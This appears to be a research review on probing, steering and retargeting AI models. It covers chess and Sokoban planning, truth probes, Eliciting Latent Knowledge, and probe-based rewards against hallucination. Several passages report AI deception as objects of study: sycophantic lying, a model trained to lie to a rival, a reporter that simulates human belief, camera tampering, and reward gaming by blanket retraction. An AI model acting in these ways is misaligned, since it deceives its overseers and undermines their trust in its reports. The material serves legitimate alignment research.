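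The network went wrong in its late layers, which tended to favor safe, quiet moves, while most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved. They also ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so a badly chosen training objective was not the cause.

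This means that someone could retarget the search to the right goal and still get the wrong behaviour, because other parts of the network can override its result. Wentworth's proposal assumes that the search determines what the system does. In Leela, that assumption holds for many positions but fails for thousands of others, and developers would have to find out why before relying on an edited goal.

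### Plans and targets in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, called targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Several groups have studied agents that learned the game by trial and error without a built-in model of its rules. The agents read the board, update their internal state several times, and then choose a move.

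Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would later push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When the experimenters made the agent wait before moving, its plan improved.

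To test whether these plans guided behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. They altered the agent's activations to discourage the short route and encourage the first step of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level by walking the long way round in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for edits based on random probes. It solved the level by pushing a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random probes.

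This is strong evidence that people can change a learned plan without destroying the agent's competence, since an intervention counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level. But the goal did not change. The agent still got the boxes to their targets, using a route it would normally have rejected.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of agent on harder levels. Their probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Edits to a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time under a looser measure that counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

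They also tried something closer to a change of goal, by editing the activations that predicted the agent's next target. These edits worked in only 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% by the generous measure. The result is discouraging for retargeting, but the agent may still have an editable target. The probe for the next target was much less accurate than the one for box directions, so the edits may have missed the representation the agent uses.

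When the experimenters stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually made a better one and followed it. We would expect this if the edits changed the plan but not whatever produces plans. Anyone hoping to control a system through its plans would therefore have to keep intervening.

Whether the agent searches depends partly on how search is defined. Bush and colleagues thought its behavior strongly resembled a search that works from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't do this. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the levels where extra thinking time helped the agent were not the ones where the search algorithm A* had to do more work.

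*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later described the mechanism in enough detail that what we call it matters less. The paper reports channels that map future movement. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Small sets of weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can develop. When paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Removing the stored information from the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

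The mechanism can work on larger boards than the agent trained on. The agent trained on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. One level doesn't establish a success rate, but a table of stored moves couldn't have solved it.

The description also suggests starting a retargeting experiment with the channels that mainly represent the targets' locations. Paths grow backward from the targets, so these channels may do the job that the destination's coordinates do in A*. Experimenters could write a false target onto an empty square and see whether the agent plans a complete route to it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues scored edits to movements and next actions, but not to targets. The edits succeeded in 86.3% of cases for planned box movements and 99.7% for the final signal that sets the next action.

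Even a clear success would show only a narrow kind of retargetability. The path-extending weights encode how a push moves a box, so they could probably serve any goal of the form "get a box to this square". They would help little with keeping the boxes as far apart as possible, and not at all with anything outside Sokoban. The agent seems to have a planner whose destination may be replaceable, but Wentworth's proposal requires a more general-purpose search.

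### Language models

In a game, the goal is often a place on the board, so experimenters can guess where to look for the network's representation of it. Planning in a language model is harder to study because the model might represent a goal in many other ways.

The best-known example of planning comes from 2025 work by Anthropic. When its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, internal concepts for possible rhyme words became active before the second line began. Replacing one of these words with another led the model to write a different line ending with the new word. The model had a target that could be changed, but that target was the last word of a line, which is a subproblem of writing the poem. In Wentworth's terms, the experiment changed an inner call, not the outermost one.

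Something similar to Leela's forgotten puzzles also happens in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite work in which intermediate layers contained the correct answer, but late layers replaced it with one that copied false examples in the prompt or agreed with the user. The model that answers factual questions could fail in the same way. An internal search might select the supported claim, but a later preference for agreeing with the user could still determine the answer.

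The limit on recursion is less serious for models that reason in writing before they answer. Each new token gives the model another pass through its layers, with everything written so far as input, so a long calculation can be spread over many passes. Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a search over possible chains of reasoning, with the language model proposing the next step. But when the reasoning is in the text, much of the goal is there too, and anyone can change that goal by writing a different prompt.

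Prompting can be thought of as a simple way to retarget a language model. The same model will write a limerick, find a bug or plan a holiday, depending on the request, so its behaviour already meets the requirements for range and competence far better than that of any edited game network. This doesn't show that the model contains a separate search with a replaceable goal, because a large collection of specialised skills that the prompt selects and combines could produce much of the same flexibility. But a developer who only wants the model to pursue a particular goal may not need to know which explanation is true.

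An internal edit therefore has to do something that a prompt can't. The maze experiment is discouraging on this point, because moving the cheese worked better than editing the channels that track it. Moving the cheese changes the network's input, much as a new prompt does.

An edit might still be better than a prompt in some cases. A prompt works through whatever training taught the model about instructions. If training rewarded convincing answers, an instruction to make only supported claims may produce answers that only sound supported. Setting the goal directly would bypass that learned interpretation, unless later layers restore it. An edit could also persist when a user or a web page gives the model different instructions, and it could use a concept in the network that people have no precise words for.

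A direct test would ask a model for the most convincing answer while editing its internal goal towards supported claims, using questions on which the two goals lead to different answers. Experimenters would then compare the results with those of an unedited model prompted for supported claims. If the edit did no better than the prompt, retargeting would have little practical value for that model, even if the search existed. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

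Finding a search could be useful even if nobody could retarget it. One participant in the debate over Wentworth's proposal suggested reading the search's target partway through training, before the model became capable enough to be dangerous. If the target was wrong, developers could start again with different training and check whether the new target was better. Retraining a large model is expensive, but the search might acquire a stable target long before training ends, so they could stop a bad run early. This avoids having to make a new goal work in a network built around an old one, but developers would still need to be able to recognise the target.

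## How is a concept found inside a model, and how is it checked?

Retargeting and probe-based rewards both begin by finding the pattern in a network's activations that tracks the chosen concept, usually with a linear probe. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study image-recognition networks. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such classifiers could fail even on negated sentences, and much of the work since has tried to establish what a given probe detects.

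### Building a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed four open models for the truth of short statements, and their procedure is typical. They started with labelled examples, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (labelled 1) and false statements of the same form (labelled 0). They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations at one layer and one token. They chose the final full stop, because a token's activations can draw on everything before it but nothing after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe turns that list into a score:

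p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · h is the probe's weighted sum of the activations. The sigmoid turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, so that a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88. A fitting algorithm chooses w and b to minimise the average of −log p over the true statements and −log(1 − p) over the false ones. The model's own weights stay as they were. (Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activations first, which does the job of b.)

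The last step is to test the probe on statements that were not used to fit it. A probe with 4,096 weights can generally separate a thousand examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit to the training examples means very little. The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues got near-perfect results from early or middle layers for simple facts, but needed much deeper layers for sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

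Another way to find a direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones and uses the result as w. An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token, and uses those weights to combine the tokens' activations before scoring. Prasad and colleagues used attention-based probes because whether a claim is unsupported depends on the text around it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers then search the dictionary for a direction that responds to their concept.

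AUROC measures only how well a probe's scores rank true statements above false ones. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly.

If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements that score 0.8 are true. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Someone who reviews the worst-scoring 1% of outputs needs only that order, but a reward uses the scores themselves. Prasad and colleagues selected their probes mainly by AUROC, then checked calibration, then looked for inconsistencies in the scores across sample text. Calibration can also change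 while the order stays the same. When *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) moved a truth probe from plain text to chat, the scores shifted by an offset, but the same direction still separated true statements from false ones.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A good score on held-out data shows that the activations contain information correlated with the concept. The model may not use that information, and the information may not represent the concept people meant.

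To test whether the model uses the direction w, experimenters steer along it and see whether behaviour changes as the concept would predict. They also need to steer along random directions of the same size, because these can affect behaviour too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered a story measure labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. Relative to the random direction, the probe's direction still moved the measure up by 24 points or down by 18 at the lower strength, so the effect was real, but a comparison with no steering would have misjudged its size.

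The best direction for reading a concept (probing) often differs from the best one for changing it (steering). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The best direction for steering differed from the best one for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means.

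Steering along the weights of an accurate probe can change activations unrelated to the concept. Suppose one activation is the concept plus some noise, h₁ = c + n, and another is only the noise, h₂ = n. The best probe is h₁ − h₂, because the noise cancels and leaves c. But the average difference between cases with and without the concept lies entirely in h₁. Steering along the probe's weights would also lower h₂, which is unrelated to the concept.

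Even a well-chosen direction may be a weak way to control a model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a benchmark on Google's Gemma 2 in which difference-of-means probes detected concepts best, but prompting steered the model better than every method that edited its internals.

Whether the model uses a representation matters more for retargeting than for rewards. Retargeting writes to the network, so it needs a representation that the search uses. A probe-based reward only reads from the network, so a signal that the model computes but doesn't use could still be a good reward. Both methods need a representation of the right concept.

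### Correctness and polish

Suppose each answer is either correct (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and either polished (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and c and s agree in 90% of the data. Someone trains a probe on correctness labels. The probe's score is 0.3c + 0.7s, perhaps because polish affects the activations much more than correctness does. They count an answer as correct if its score is above 0.5.

| Correct (c) | Polished (s) | Answers out of 100 | Score | Probe's verdict |
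|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 1.0 | correct |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.3 | incorrect |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.7 | correct |
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 0.0 | incorrect |

The probe's verdict follows polish, so it is right on the 90 answers out of 100 where polish and correctness agree, and wrong on the ten where they differ. The probe still has an AUROC of 0.99, because it ranks only 25 of the 2,500 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in the wrong order. Testing on a random held-out sample would not reveal the problem, because correctness and polish would agree just as often there.

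Now suppose someone polishes every answer without correcting any. Every score is then at least 0.7, so all 100 answers pass, and the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.85 even though half of the answers are still wrong. Correcting every answer without polishing any would have raised the average only to 0.65. The threshold no longer catches any errors, although correct answers still score higher (1.0) than incorrect ones (0.7).

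Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found something similar in four real models, with the model's judgement of its own answer in the role of polish. Lu sampled answers to maths problems and questions about film actors, recorded the activations at the end of each answer, then asked the model in a separate prompt whether the answer was correct. Keeping only confident judgements, Lu sorted the answers into four groups and averaged the activations in each: correct and endorsed (A), correct and rejected (B), wrong and endorsed (C), wrong and rejected (D). The difference between the two groups where correctness and judgement agree splits exactly into two parts:

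A − D = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] + ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

One part is the effect of the model's endorsement, and the other is the effect of correctness. Groups A and D alone can't separate the two effects, but B and C can, because endorsement and correctness predict opposite rankings for them. Lu fitted a difference-of-means direction to correctness labels in one subject and tested it on the conflict cases (B and C) in the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The endorsement effect transferred between subjects in every model, while the correctness effect was below chance each time. Lu selected cases where the model confidently disagreed with the correctness labels, so the results don't measure how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

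Whether this is a flaw in the probe depends on what the developers want. In the running example, they want the model to state only what it has reason to believe, so a probe that tracks the model's judgement may suit them better than one that tracks the facts. However, it would still give a high score to any false statement that the model judges to be true.

### Truth probes outside their training data

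Recent tests of truth probes use statements where truth differs from other properties the probe might have learned. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. We'd expect this if the probes had learned whether a city and a country belong together. Such a probe would give "The city of Paris is not in Australia" a low score, even though it is true, because Paris and Australia don't belong together. Probes from the middle layers, trained on the same plain statements, handled negation well.

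Researchers have disagreed about whether models have a general direction for truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks mostly pointed in nearly unrelated directions and failed to transfer between tasks. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts did better on a broad multiple-choice exam than probes trained on the exam's own questions.

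Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both can be right, because a model contains general and specific truth directions, and a probe trained on one kind of data finds a mixture of the two. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the other four. These probes mostly failed on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. The AUROC was about 0.55 in both cases. But a single probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a general direction did exist.

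Ying and colleagues also explain why earlier comparisons of directions were misleading. Activations barely vary along most of this model's 8,192 dimensions, so large differences between two probes along those dimensions don't affect any score. A similarity measure that gives those dimensions less weight accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. The general direction still worked poorly for steering. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the preference for correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly weakened it.

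von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception against three rival concepts. To separate truth from compliance, for example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In another set, earlier examples in the prompt made false answers more likely than true ones. In the third, the model played a character who privately held a false belief. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed to flag falsehoods when the model played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

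The same paper introduces a probe trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions. This probe passed all three tests, an encouraging result because it suggests that better training data can fix a good part of the problem. But the tests rule out only the rival explanations that someone thought to check.

### When nobody can label the deciding cases

All these tests rely on examples where the rival concepts disagree and someone knows the right answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers what happens when people have no such examples.

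"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and selects a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But a sequence that tampers with the camera, or swaps the diamond for a fake, may look just as good. To predict the video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a reporter, an additional output that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

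The reporter could learn to translate what the AI represents into an answer, as the developers want, or it could learn to predict what a person would believe after watching the video. The report calls these the direct translator and the human simulator. The developers can train only on cases that people can judge, and both reporters give the same answers in those cases, as if correctness and polish in the earlier example agreed in 100% of the labelled data. If people make mistakes in labelling, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

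Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. The developers could ask someone to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates those other people would get some answers wrong. But one that simulates a better-informed person would get them right and still fail when the AI tampers with the camera in a way that no person understands. Christiano and colleagues find the same kind of problem when AI assistants help people learn more.

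In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) reproduced the problem on a small scale by training a model on a game in which it had to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials they are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must sum to 1.

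Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival on every test trial. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may simply have read a copy. Its perfect score also doesn't show whether the model used the bit. Steering along this probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 at the layers and strengths Jayabahu tried, but steering tests of this kind can't establish whether the model used the bit either.

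In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials, so ordinary validation did not show that one of them would fail. Training on both kinds of trial solves the problem here, but it requires labelled examples of the model lying, which the owners of the vault don't have. Reading from an earlier layer often worked too, but choosing the right layer would require the same labels.

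Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well, training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would think. Their example is an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer who labels every training snippet correctly but would miss subtler bugs. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, a sufficiently capable agent is certain to report what the evaluator would think.

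The theorem covers feedback that depends only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a possible solution. A probe uses more than behaviour, but people still fit it to labels, so the same ambiguity can arise there. A linear probe would have an advantage if the model's own information were simpler to read than its prediction of human opinion, but a model trained on human writing probably represents human opinion in an easily readable form too.

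Other replies try to make training favour the direct translator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, but the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits the video. A contest entry, *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, proposes forcing the AI to predict through human concepts, so that simulating a person would make its predictions worse. This would presumably make the predictions less accurate wherever the best concepts aren't human ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model will extend the pattern past the best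 evaluator it has seen, but nobody has labels for that step.

### New cases and new concepts

A direction that passes every test may still change meaning in a new context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a factuality direction in Gemma 3 using basic yes/no questions. When they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers, the direction began to score false answers as factual. They corrected this by fitting a new direction with opposite-day examples included. But after they replayed a conversation in which an AI came to describe itself as a god, the new direction also reversed for questions related to the conversation, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Steering along a fixed direction could also have very different effects at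 different points in a conversation.

A probe trained on clear truths and clear falsehoods will also score cases its labels never covered, such as a joke, a forecast or a claim that is technically true but misleading, and nobody has decided what those scores should be. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also requires a truth probe to avoid classifying statements that are neither true nor false. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and ask only for right answers to straightforward questions. Setting them aside is reasonable for a warning system, but optimising a model for a high score can push it towards whichever borderline cases score well.

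Further training can also change which cases a model groups under one concept. Ying and colleagues compared Llama 70B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it. Developers who find a concept of truth in the early model therefore cannot assume that it will cover the same cases after further training.

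In the most extreme case, the model stops using the concept. The vault's AI might represent only what is at each point in space, not the diamond as an object. A reporter could still find the diamond by checking every point. But Christiano and colleagues worry that the best model of the world might "throw away all of those familiar nodes", leaving nothing that people recognise. They call this ontology mismatch. They hope that people who could inspect such a model would know the right translation when they saw it, but they have no general procedure for confirming it. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, capable systems should keep enough of our concepts to avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues assume there is no mismatch in order to prove their theorem, and leave open what would count as an honest answer when a question refers to something with no counterpart in the model.

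## How can a probe serve as a reward?

Researchers first put a probe into a reward to reduce sycophancy. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe on the activations of a reward model, using about 400 labelled answers. Their combined score was R − λS, where R is the ordinary reward, S is the probe's sycophancy score, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they kept the comment with the highest reward. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the feedback depended more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem when they used the ordinary reward, but less when they used the combined score. They didn't train a language model on the combined score, so the experiment shows only that the score can pick out less sycophantic answers from those a model already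 writes.

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on probe scores to try to reduce hallucinations. These are false or invented claims that a model presents as fact. The prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Each question came with an instruction to give plenty of specific detail, so the model couldn't avoid errors by staying vague.

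### From fact-checks to probes

First, Gemma wrote four answers to each question, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed every checkable claim in them, such as names, dates and citations. Gemini then searched the web and marked each claim as supported, unsupported or undecided. It checked each claim twice, and a claim counted as supported or unsupported only if both checks agreed. This produced labels for about 5 million claims, roughly 65 per answer, and 23% of the claims were unsupported.

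For each unsupported claim, a prompt then told Gemma that a grader had questioned the claim in a student's text, and asked it to keep the claim, retract it by admitting that it didn't know, or correct it with something specific. Gemma kept 39% of the unsupported claims. Gemini graded the retractions and corrections, again with web search. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, but 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

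Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. A localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends. A classification probe estimates how likely the claim is to be unsupported. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers. A retraction probe and a correction probe estimate how likely Gemini would be to accept each kind of repair. These probes are more complex than the linear ones in earlier sections (the localisation probe is itself a small transformer), but they take far less compute to run than Gemini. They have no access to outside sources, so they depend entirely on what Gemma's activations contain.

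An ordinary reward model also learns to imitate expensive judgements, but developers usually make one by fine-tuning a whole language model, which can learn many different rules that fit the same labels. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe on existing activations has fewer ways to go wrong and needs fewer examples, because the network has already learned the relevant concepts.

### One claim's path to a reward

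During training, the policy writes long answers, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads them. Using a frozen copy prevents the policy from raising its score just by changing its own activations. The system can select any claim that the classification probe scores at 0.7 or higher, and the policy then writes 32 repairs of that claim. These repairs, not the long answers, are the rollouts that receive rewards.

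One answer in the evaluation stated that in 2005 the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business. The Commission did block a merger between the two companies, but in 2019. Suppose this claim appears in training, the classification probe scores it 0.83, and the policy writes the four repairs below. All the scores are invented, but the calculations follow the paper's rules.

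| Repair | Probe score | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the year to 2019 | 0.88 | 0.88 | +0.48 |
| Changes the year to 2008 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Withdraws the 2005 date and admits not knowing | 0.90 | (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.65 = 0.52 | +0.12 |
| Mentions that some details may be wrong | not used | 0 | −0.40 |

The average reward is 0.40. Policy-gradient training makes the first and third repairs more likely and the other two less likely.

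The last repair earns nothing because it is too vague. Before the probe's score counts, the original Gemma acts as a judge and checks in words whether the repair is readable and whether it identifies what it is changing or withdrawing. Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

A repair that is unreadable or too long gets −0.2, and one that fails the relevance check gets 0. Any other repair gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A correction that passes these checks but is not specific enough can get at most 0.65.

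Retractions earn less because they are easier. Without a discount, the policy could do well by retracting everything. Multiplying by 0.65 keeps even a perfect retraction below a good correction. The 0.10 in the example is an additional charge that adjusts during training:

new charge = old charge + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

When retractions make up more than 40% of the valid repairs, the penalty rises. The test results suggest that this increase was necessary. After 60 training steps, the model correctly retracted 50% of the real errors that the probes caught, but fixed fewer than 3%. By step 96, it retracted 21% and fixed 10%. By the end of training, at step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The combined success rate was therefore about the same at step 60 as at the end, and much of the later training replaced retractions with fixes.

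The most important difference in the example is between the repairs that give 2019 and 2008. The correction probe can favor 2019 only if the frozen Gemma's activations for the two sentences differ in a way that reflects which is right. If Gemma never learned the date, both corrections may score low. The policy then gets more reward by retracting, since a correction is better only if its reward averages over 0.52. If the probes are reliable, the reward therefore encourages the policy to correct an error when it has learned the right fact and to retract the claim otherwise.

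Prasad and colleagues also applied a KL penalty, but after 192 steps they replaced its reference model with the policy from that step. For the rest of training, the penalty limited further change without pulling the policy back towards the original Gemma.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test questions. This figure includes the effects of both changing the model and running the probes while it answers. The table shows the average number of unsupported claims per answer, calculated from the paper's results for three random seeds.

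| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the net number of claims repaired | 7.4 | 13 |

The first 10 points of the reduction come from the trained model alone, and would remain if someone used it without any probes. Only this part is entirely a change in how the model answers questions. The gain is modest but interesting, because the reward never rated the original claims. Practice at repairing unsupported claims seems to have made the model a little less likely to produce them.

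The largest part, 35 points, comes from inserting repairs into the answer. When the classification probe flags a claim, the model writes a repair, typically starting with something like "actually, let me check that", and continues from there. Later claims are then less likely to build on the error, and seeing the repair may also make the model more careful. It makes fewer claims per answer than the original (59.1 compared with 63.6), but the share that are unsupported also falls, from 28% to 16%.

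The last 13 points come from the repairs themselves. On average, the model corrects or retracts 3.1 unsupported claims per answer, but it also changes 0.9 supported claims that the probe flagged by mistake, for a net gain of 2.2. The original false claim stays in the text before its repair, so a reader still sees about 9.6 unsupported claims per answer. The probes catch only 56% of the errors, which limits how much even perfect repairs could achieve.

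The headline figure also includes best-of-32 sampling. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 repairs. The system picks the most common type of action, then the repair of that type that the relevant probe scores highest. The sampling adds little to the total, since the reduction is still about 57% with one repair per claim, based on the paper's counts.

The probes and insertions have a large effect even without reward training. With the same monitoring and inserted repairs, the original Gemma reduces errors by about 31%, just over half of the headline improvement, even though its repairs are clumsy. Prasad and colleagues attribute 24.9 points of this reduction to the effect of insertion on later text. The trained model also achieves a 31% reduction when the system records its repairs separately and leaves the answer unchanged.

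Comparing the two models in the same setup isolates the effect of training on the probes' scores, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the reduction in both setups. With one inserted repair per flagged claim, the reduction rises from 31% to 57%. With separately recorded repairs, it rises from about 6% to 31%, as inferred from the paper's counts.

### Did the activations help?

Prasad and colleagues tested whether Gemma could have provided the same reward in words. For each flagged claim, they sampled 256 repairs from the untrained model and chose one using either the probes or Gemma's written ratings from 1 to 10. Repairs chosen by the probes succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 22% for those chosen by written ratings and 17% for a single repair with no selection. Like the results of Gekhman and colleagues, this suggests that the activations contained useful information that the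 model didn't express when asked. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its written ratings made it hallucinate more, but the team didn't repeat that test with the final method.

They also tried training Gemma without the reward, by having it imitate repairs from the data used for the probes. With monitoring and inserted repairs, this reduced hallucinations by 39.4%, which was better than the original model but well below the 57% from reward training. It did not reduce hallucinations in the model's own answers. They ran this comparison with only one seed.

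These baselines leave out an obvious alternative, an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. It might have performed just as well, though perhaps it would have taken more compute to run. The experiment shows that activations can provide a useful reward and that they beat Gemma's own ratings, but not that they beat every other way of learning from Gemini's judgements.

### Checks on the trained model

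A model can reduce its errors by making fewer claims or by becoming worse at other things. Without inserted repairs, the trained Gemma made 63.4 claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6. Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, and chose the trained model's answer in 50.9% of them. This is reassuring about style, but it also means the 10% reduction in hallucinations was too small to produce a clear overall preference.

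On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than one point. But the testing setup seems to have seriously underestimated Gemma's ability in mathematics. The original model scored 23.3 on the MATH benchmark, while Google reports 83.8. A setup that missed most of this ability before training could easily have missed a loss afterwards.

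Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose among 32 repairs, reading activations from either the original Gemma or the trained one. The chosen repairs succeeded about 55% of the time in both cases. A developer can therefore run the trained model without keeping the original in memory to supply activations.

However, choosing with a probe helped less after training. Before training, choosing from 32 repairs raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. After training, it raised the rate only from 52% to 55%. The trained model's 32 repairs may have been more alike, leaving less to choose from. The probes may also have become worse at separating good repairs from bad ones, because training had already pushed all the repairs towards high scores. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations,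 but the second would be a reason for caution about training for longer.

### The cost argument

Each training step needed rewards for 32,768 repairs. Prasad and colleagues estimated what it would have cost to have Gemini grade them with web search, at $35 per thousand searches:

32,768 repairs × 300 steps × $35 / 1,000 = $344,064

Calculating the probe-based rewards for the same 300 training steps took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, this cost about $3,818, one-ninetieth of the cost of Gemini's searches.

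The estimate for Gemini includes only the search fees, so it leaves out part of the cost. But it also assumes that training would need as many rewards from Gemini as from the probes, and fewer might be enough if Gemini's grades were more accurate.

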